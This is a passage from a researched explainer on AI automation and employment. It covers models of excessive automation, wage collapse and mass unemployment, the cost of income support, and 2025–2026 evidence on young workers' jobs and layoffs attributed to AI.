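The abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap* first claimed that "only" such a tax could solve the problem, but a later wording, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, says that it "can". The newsletter criticises the tax from the left as too mild for such a deep problem, and wants society to coordinate investment in AI. It also draws on the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often invest because they fear that rivals will do so first, even when they doubt that the investment will pay. The layoff-trap model leaves out this fear and assumes that firms know exactly how much automation will save them. The fear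 could make real firms automate more than the formula predicts, even where the AI turns out to save nothing.

### Where the money goes

The numbers in the example are invented, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not estimate the model from data. The model's credibility therefore depends on its assumptions, some of which they relax.

**Prices.** Output in the basic version never changes, so a fall in spending appears entirely as a lower price. Automating one more task saves customers 0.35 on the same goods, but the model's measure of welfare omits this saving and counts only profits and workers' income. By that measure, someone who valued a dollar of workers' income as highly as a dollar of profit would reject all automation in the example, even though AI does the work for less than a third of the wage. If the customers' saving were also counted, the first automated task would leave the total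 unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in the version with more productive AI, where lower prices let each dollar buy more.

Lower prices also don't bring in more money from customers elsewhere. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, gives the example of cash machines, which were supposed to replace bank tellers. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose. If an industry's sales grow that much, it may need more staff for the tasks that remain.

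**Owners' spending.** In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, and the gap would close completely only as the share of profits they spent there approached 100%. Before the paper appeared, the economist Albrecht wrote about a Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. He points out that if labour's share of national income fell from 56% to 46%, income would shift to the owners of capital, who spend some of it and save the rest, and that savings finance investment. In the scenario, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

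This is a good reply to the idea that the money vanishes, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income, as Albrecht says, but that remains true in a recession, when output and income fall together. Savings pay for new investment only if companies want to invest. Lack of investment is not an obvious danger while they are building data centres on this scale, but it would become a more serious one if the building stopped.

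Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single sector, which they regard as a cautious choice because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. They are right, but these wider losses also weaken the link between competition and excessive automation. Claims handlers, for example, spend very little of their pay on insurance. If they spent 2% of it there, a monopoly insurer would count lost sales of only 0.014 per task and automate 69% of its tasks, almost as many as insurers in a crowded market would. Nearly all the lost sales would fall on businesses that don't compete with it, such as supermarkets, landlords and car makers.

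If the "sector" is instead the whole economy, workers spend most of their income in it, so *ℓ* is large, but owners also spend or invest most of theirs in it, which shrinks the gap between the two groups. The example uses an intermediate case in which workers spend half their wages in the sector and owners spend nothing there. It is unclear what real market fits this case, though a town dominated by one industry whose shareholders live elsewhere might come close.

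The model has neither a central bank that cuts interest rates when spending falls nor a government that cuts taxes. A fixed basic income makes no difference in the model because it doesn't respond to layoffs, but a central bank would. If the central bank kept total spending constant, automation would no longer reduce other firms' sales, and the share firms choose to automate and the jointly best share would both be 70%. Real central banks are slower and less precise, and they have less room to act when interest rates are already near zero. Even perfect stabilisation would protect firms' sales but not the people who had lost their jobs. Still, because policy can respond to falling spending, a lasting shortage of demand requires a policy failure as well as a wave of layoffs.

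**Wages and new firms.** Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow both to adjust. If layoffs pushed the wage from 1 down to 0.8, automation would save less, and at that wage the firms would automate 46% of tasks where 22% would be jointly best. The gap shrinks from 30 to 24 percentage points, but workers pay for the improvement with lower wages. (What happens to wages in the long run is a separate question, which depends on how much work AI leaves for people.)

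The threat of automation can also protect existing firms from competition by keeping new firms out, even if no firm automates. Take a market with no integration costs, where AI costs 0.6, workers spend all their wages in the sector and nothing replaces the income they lose. Customers from outside spend 10. Two firms would not automate, and each would earn 5. A third would earn 3.33 if nobody automated, enough to cover an entry cost of 3. But with three firms, automation becomes the dominant strategy and each firm's profit falls to 2.73, so the third firm stays out.

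If the trap exists, one sign would be falling profits at firms that had cut costs through mass layoffs, since lower costs normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They say layoffs have not yet been large enough for the effect to be detectable, so Boston University describes the paper as identifying a structural vulnerability and not an active crisis. Falling profits would also be hard to interpret, because profits fall when competitors pass their savings on to customers, as the insurers did in the example of ordinary progress.

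### Too much automation without a rival

Other economists have found reasons to expect too much automation that do not depend on lost sales, and their models rest on more data.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) start from two difficulties that displaced workers face. Finding and learning a new occupation takes time, and people between jobs cannot easily borrow against their future pay. A worker whose income will recover in five years may therefore have to cut spending sharply now, which makes a dollar today worth much more to them than a dollar later. But the firm compares present and future profits at the market interest rate. It automates at a speed that suits its shareholders and ignores that workers' losses come when they can least afford them.

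The remedy is to slow automation while workers move to new occupations, then stop intervening. Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of their model to the American economy, including wage trends by occupation since 1980. The best policy they found is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

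The gain is real but modest, and more people would lose from the tax than the theory alone suggests. In the simpler version of the model, a tax combined with help in the labour market can benefit displaced workers without harming the rest. The government could instead pay displaced workers directly, but Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation. The calculation is based on the pace of past automation. If AI displaced people much faster, more of them would be looking for work at the same time, and slowing automation might be worth more.

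Beraja and Zorzi model a single representative firm, which automates too fast even though it has no rivals to keep up with.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) examines jobs that pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent. It may come from union contracts, licensing rules or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $24. The firm saves $3 by automating, but the economy spends $24 on the machine to free labour worth only $20 in its next use, so it loses $4. Firms automate the best-paid of these jobs most often, because doing so saves them the most.

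Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect jobs with rents. On average, the jobs that automation eliminated had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. They estimate that cheaper production raised productivity by 3% over the period, but that the loss of these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain, leaving a net gain of between 0.3% and 1.3%.

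Those figures are much stronger evidence of wasteful automation than anything in the layoff-trap model, though they concern industrial robots and office software rather than the AI systems of the 2020s. They also depend on measuring rents, which nobody can observe directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer rents from pay differences between similar workers, the wages people lose after being laid off, and how rarely people quit. If some of the extra pay was a reward for skills missing from the data, less of the automation was wasteful than they estimate.

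Competition for customers doesn't cause the waste here either, since a monopolist that had to pay $27 would also buy the machine. Rivalry could still affect how quickly the jobs disappear, because a monopolist might be able to afford to keep its staff while a firm with thin margins might not. But Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that a lack of competition for workers has the same effect as rents. A large employer in a small town may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, so an extra worker costs it more than that worker's wage, and a machine looks cheaper. More competition among employers for the same workers would weaken that reason to automate.

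## How automation could cause mass unemployment

Excessive automation and mass unemployment can each happen without the other. Whether automation causes mass unemployment depends on how much work is left for people and what it pays. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why earlier waves of automation left plenty of work, and why the next one might not.

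### Losing tasks and gaining them

In their model, production consists of many tasks, and automation affects workers in three ways. Machines displace them from some tasks. Lower costs lead customers to buy more, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear, which people do better than machines. Automation always reduces the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, but it can raise or lower total demand for workers. New tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for workers.

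Suppose an industry sells 1,000 units a week. Each unit takes ten tasks, and each task takes one hour of work at $20, so a unit costs $200 to make. AI then takes over four of the tasks at $5 each. A unit now costs $140 to make and needs six hours of human work.

| | Units sold | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Price falls 30%, sales rise 30%** | 1,300 | 7,800 |
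| **Price falls 30%, sales double** | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| **Sales rise 30%, and a new service needs 3,000 hours** | 1,300 | 10,800 |
| **AI costs $19 a task, so price falls 2% and sales rise 2%** | 1,020 | 6,120 |

Employment in the industry grows only if sales rise by more than two thirds or new work appears. The last row is the worst for workers, because the AI does the same four tasks but saves so little money that customers hardly buy more. These figures cover only one industry, so they don't show the effect on the whole economy. In the second row, customers spend $18,000 a week less on the product, and if they spend that money elsewhere, they create work there.

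New tasks do not appear at a guaranteed rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their article partly because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity growth weakened.

### If AI can do every task

The model is much less reassuring if AI can also do the new tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured as the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Some tasks will always remain for humans if human work has no maximum complexity. But the brain's finite capacity suggests that there is a maximum, in which case AI will eventually be able to do all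 human work.

At this level of detail, they argue, new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what the result should be, writes a draft, reads the output and judges it. People did all these things before generative AI existed. An AI that could do every basic task could therefore do a new job as soon as somebody invented it.

The table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of capital for every worker, where one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), so a shortage in one holds back the others.

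| Share of tasks automated | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| **50%** | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| **70%** | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| **80%** | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| **90%** | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| **91% or more** | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In one model of automation, workers benefit greatly at first. The tasks left to people become bottlenecks, so employers pay well for them. Beyond about 70% automation, the same number of workers crowd into too few tasks, which pushes pay down. From 91%, some workers have to compete directly with machines, and an hour of human work earns the same as an hour of machine work. Pay can fall very suddenly, dropping by about 85% as automation rises from 83% to 91% in a version of the model where tasks are even harder to substitute for one another.

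The table uses a fixed amount of capital. In reality, a more productive economy builds more machines, which makes workers scarcer again and raises their pay. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rises about 2% a year |
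| **Baseline AGI** | Every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before the 20 years are up |
| **Aggressive AGI** | Every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| **Bout of automation** | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapses, then recovers from about year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output ends up growing by 18% a year, while pay stays flat at about 64% below its starting level. Even if human tasks never run out, pay depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the same parameters, pay keeps rising in the long run only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and it rises fastest when that share shrinks by 9% a year. Scarce minerals or land hurt pay by limiting how much capital the economy can usefully build, while automated research helps by raising the productivity of everything, including people.

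These simulations are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how complex human tasks are and because Korinek and Suh took the figures of 5 and 20 years from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy where computers could do any valuable work given enough computing power, and where the supply of computing power keeps growing. Employers would then pay a person no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

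Suppose AI needs 20 chip-hours to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour, and a chip-hour costs $2. The bookkeeper can then earn at most $40 an hour. If better algorithms cut this to 5 chip-hours and the price of a chip-hour falls to $1, the maximum drops to $5 an hour. AI developers lower this maximum wage when they undercut each other on price.

Restrepo expects the ceiling to settle above zero, because algorithms cannot improve forever and computing power always has other valuable uses. But labour's share of income still tends to zero. Suppose all the work that people can do is worth 100 units of computing power. If the economy has another 100 units in its data centres, workers receive half of all income. If it has 900, they receive 10%, and if it has 9,900, they receive 1%. Their share falls because the rest of the economy grows while their pay stays the same.

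That point may be some way off. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. (AI might need far less computing power than a brain for the same work, or far more.)

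Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could withdraw into a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn their old wages. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, find this much less certain, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas people today already work alongside many machines. In the wage table above, pay under full automation equals pay under no automation, as Restrepo's argument requires, but it is almost 80% below the peak in between. Restrepo concedes that the argument also fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

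### No jobs, bad jobs or a bad decade

In both models, everyone works for whatever their work is worth, so neither strictly predicts unemployment. People become unemployed when their work is worth less than the minimum wage or less than they are willing to accept. If employers will pay a bookkeeper at most $5 an hour and the minimum wage is $10, nobody hires the bookkeeper. If the government abolishes the minimum wage, the bookkeeper may find a job but can't live on the pay. The same technology can therefore produce mass unemployment in one country and mass poverty among people with jobs in another. The official unemployment rate could miss both, since it counts the working poor as employed and leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

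Automation could also cause unemployment through a long, painful transition, in which there is enough decently paid work but the people who lost their jobs lack the skills for it or live in the wrong place. Suppose automation eliminates a fifth of all jobs, and each displaced worker needs two years to find and learn another. If the losses are spread over 20 years, about 2% of the workforce is between jobs at any time because of AI. If they are spread over five years, the figure is 8%, and if they all come within two years, it reaches 20%. Slow change also lets firms shrink without layoffs. If 3% of an occupation's workers retire each year and none are replaced, the occupation is about a quarter smaller after ten years.

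Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if chips are scarce, because firms can then automate only as fast as new data centres open. If chips are plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can let firms automate a task almost at once. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do would earn large temporary premiums, while other workers' pay would drop suddenly.

Amodei argues that AI could displace people for longer than earlier technologies did, because it substitutes for human thinking in general and is spreading faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These measures give people time to adjust, which helps in a transition but helps much less if the old wages never come back. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by permanently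 holding back automation, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

### Why people might keep their jobs anyway

The theory of comparative advantage says that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same should hold for people and AI. Suppose a chip can spend an hour either handling ten customer calls or doing drug research worth $100, and a person can also handle ten calls in an hour. Using the chip for calls means losing $100 of research, so it makes sense to hire a person for the calls at up to $100 an hour. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* describes a common metaphor for this, in which AI might trade with people as people might trade with ants.

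The argument is sound, but it shows only that human work will be worth something. As the number of chips grows, firms run out of uses worth $100 per chip-hour. Once the next best use of a chip-hour is worth $3, an hour of answering calls is worth $3 too. If managing a person and correcting their mistakes costs more than $3 an hour, a firm has no reason to hire them. AI would also do essential work, although the trade analogy might suggest that this would be left to people. Restrepo points out that because the number of people is limited, any essential work left entirely to them would hold back growth, so the economy would put computing power into that work too.

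A surgeon, a site inspector or a nurse may be essential to work that is otherwise automated, and employers will pay a great deal for the tasks AI can't do. This is why pay rises so steeply in the first half of the wage table. But the protection workers get from being essential starts to fail well before AI can do everything, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. It disappears when AI can do the last of those tasks cheaply.

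The cost of automating jobs could delay mass unemployment for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate from computer vision research that human labour would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. But a general-purpose model can spread its development costs over far more customers than an image-recognition system can. Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computing power would have. At that rate of progress, a task that is too expensive to automate now may not stay that way for long.

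**Demand for human service.** Some customers want a human to provide the service. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement, which computing power cannot supply. This demand can sustain workers' income even if AI is a perfect and almost free substitute. If people insist on human providers for services that take up 20% of all spending, workers receive about 20% of national income however cheap AI becomes. If the economy also grows tenfold, their total pay is more than three times what it was when they received 60% of the smaller economy.

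It is unclear how much work people would insist on having humans do. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh think priests, judges and lawmakers might remain human by choice, but expect pressure to give up human judges if AI judges are demonstrably fairer. A preference for humans also doesn't guarantee work for everyone. Spectators, for example, want to watch the best athletes, not average ones.

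Historically, the best reply to predictions of mass unemployment has been that new kinds of work appear. That reply holds as long as people learn new jobs faster than AI does. It fails completely if AI can do any basic task, for the reason Korinek and Suh give. People would still invent new jobs, but employers would not need to hire people for them.

### When it could happen

It is uncertain when AI will be able to do this much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that closed in February 2026, 69 economists gave an average 14% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work. They gave a 47% chance to more moderate progress, in which AI manages complex business roles and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. The economists'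 combined estimate for the two scenarios was 61%, compared with 62% among AI experts and 55% among superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions).

Some people in the industry expect faster progress. Amodei thinks that another year or two of AI improvement at the current pace is likely to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He runs a company that sells AI, but independent forecasters now expect earlier dates too. The AI Futures Project's dates were already early, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. However, one of its main milestones concerns a single occupation, as it requires an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have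 shortened their estimates in recent years and none is especially reliable. AGI before 2030 falls within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree.

Economists expect milder effects than the models produce. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050 if AI made this very rapid progress. The economists attributed about half of the fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% range for the share in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. They expected unemployment of only 6%. They expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

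Part of the gap comes from the scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks but not all. The rest comes from a belief that businesses adopt new technology slowly and that shortages of power, chips and skilled people will persist. Electricity and computers did take decades to raise productivity, but that precedent is a weaker guide if AI can do most of the work of installing itself.

### Paying people who cannot earn enough

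Amodei suggests that fast growth should create the tax base to support people if demand for their work falls permanently. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates what this would require in the United States, using as a benchmark a payment of $12,000 a year to every adult, which would cost 11% of national income. Nayebi assumes that 42% of tasks can be automated and that no new tasks appear. In this scenario, running AI takes 60% of the income it generates, and the government collects 14.5% of the rest, in line with the federal tax rate American companies actually pay.

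Nayebi finds that AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as earlier automation, or 3.2 times if the government collected a third. But the 5.6 figure cannot be right, because a government that collects 14.5% of the remaining 40% gets only 5.8% of AI income. Even if AI income made up the entire economy, that would raise 5.8% of national income, about half the cost of the payment. The last column of the table shows what share of national income would have to go to AI and other automated capital under Nayebi's assumptions.

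| Size of the payments | Share the government collects | AI productivity needed | Share of national income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11% of national income** | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% (impossible) |
| **11%** | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| **5%** | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| **5%** | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

The assumption about running costs makes these figures too pessimistic, because most of that 60% is income for chip makers and power companies, which a government can also tax. A government can also collect more through public ownership. Norway, for example, invests its oil revenue in a fund for long-term public benefit. Competition between AI developers, however, leaves less profit to tax because it passes the gains to customers through lower prices.

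Income support is easiest to fund in the extreme case where workers receive almost none of national income. If their share fell to 1%, as in Restrepo's long-run scenario, a tax of about 11% on the rest of national income would cover the full $12,000 yardstick. Funding it is much harder in the years before that, when AI may have replaced many workers but still accounts for a modest share of national income. Thompson and colleagues warn that by the time the money is available, the owners of AI may have enough political power to decide how much of it everyone else receives.

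## What employment data show so far

In late 2026 most Americans who want a job still have one. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers shed jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but that the unemployment rate fell to 4%. The two figures can briefly move in opposite directions because the job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households.

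*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. According to the report, white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The country now has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers think this gap comes mostly from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off. AI may be one cause, but they also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The 1.5 million estimate also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without AI.

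### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

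From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same measure gave 15% with data up to July 2025. The 13% emphasised in the first version of the study came from a different method. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

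The 19% is a relative figure, and far fewer than 19% of young people have lost work. For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 employed in the sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group. But some of the 47 might otherwise have taken exposed jobs, and each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed groups and raising it in the others.

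Employers made the change by hiring less. Since 2022, young people in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, which is the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish these occupations from those where people work alongside AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over is associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, while more work alongside AI is associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

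The main difficulty for this study is separating AI exposure from education. Young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the group of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes that difference. Controlling for its share of college graduates halves the difference to 9 points, and with all the main controls together it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI could also be affecting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

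*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the government's household survey, also finds that the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell relative to older workers and other occupations, although it hardly changed in absolute terms. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors. For new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

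These studies compare occupations or majors, so they can't show whether the employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) examined this using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to bring generative AI into its business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising. The timing calls for caution, because few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also have had other reasons to cut back, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

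### Studies that find little effect

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces whether they and their employers used AI, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. They compared users of AI chatbots with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived, and found no effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

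Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI caused the American decline. Most employers in these occupations had adopted AI in some form, so it also shows that employers can adopt AI without replacing staff.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies had the AI agents of 2026. The comparison would also miss anything that affected both groups of workplaces equally. For example, if adopters need fewer juniors and other firms hire fewer because they lose customers to adopters, junior employment would fall in both groups and the difference between them could be zero. Firms might also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later.

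The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks whether the mix of occupations across the economy is changing. Its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

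Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). The paper looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when that year's class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

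### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures.

| Study | What it compares | Latest data | What it could miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brynjolfsson and colleagues** | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Other causes that affect the same occupations |
| **Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger** | Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms | 2025 | Other differences between the firms |
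| **Humlum and Vestergaard** | Danish users and non-users, and their workplaces | December 2024 | Newer AI, and effects on both groups |
| **Yale Budget Lab** | The occupational mix over time | Update of October 2026 | Losses in one small age group |
| **Fairlie and Wu** | Graduate unemployment with earlier summers | August 2026 | Graduates who settle for worse jobs |

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11% fall in their exposed jobs amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs, which would barely affect economy-wide measures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, though not in an exposed occupation. Employers could therefore be hiring fewer young people for exposed work, as the payroll data show, while total employment and graduate unemployment stay about the same.

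The cause of the gap in the payroll data is harder to settle. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and many technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Hiring has also slowed across the economy since 2022, and workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs. This is hardest on people looking for their first job, and in occupations exposed to AI, many people start after college, at 22 or later. A general slowdown could therefore look like an effect of AI on this age group. The slowdown probably does not explain the whole gap, because the same gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

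Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release. AI-exposed occupations held up better than others during the pandemic and then lost that advantage. By November 2022 they were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later fall goes beyond a return to normal.

Studies get similar results whether they measure exposure to AI by ratings of what it could do or by records of what people ask Claude to do. Results change more when researchers measure which employers have adopted AI, and the American and Danish studies that do this contradict each other. AI probably explains part of the fall in young people's hiring, because the losses are largest where people hand tasks over to it. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 19% to AI.

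### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28% of the month's total and more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, 21% of all cuts in that period, and 214,218 since 2023, when the firm began tracking AI separately.

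Employers are attributing a growing share of announced job cuts to AI, while the total number of cuts is falling. According to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Technology companies made about a quarter of them. In November, however, the employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest total on record.

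The count can overstate AI's effect. It records plans, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count also relies on employers' explanations, and investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than falling sales or bad planning. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) cites a January report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives linked to AI resulted from earlier overhiring.

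But the count also leaves out jobs that employers decided not to fill, which account for most of the losses in the payroll data. Even if AI caused all the cuts attributed to it in 2026, they amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

### Block's cut of 4,000 jobs

Layoffs at Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, show how hard it is to check such a claim. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees, leaving just under 6,000. He said AI tools and smaller, flatter teams had changed what it takes to run a company. He also stressed that the business was strong, and its gross profit in the previous quarter had indeed risen by 24%.

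Block's job cuts had possible explanations other than AI at the time. Dorsey acknowledged that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that a smaller round of cuts was already under way. Block's shares rose by nearly 18% the day after the large cut, so investors rewarded the decision whatever its cause. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that Dorsey said the chain of command had been holding up information and that Block wanted fewer managers. That fits his earlier remark about flatter teams, but a company can remove layers of management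 without AI.

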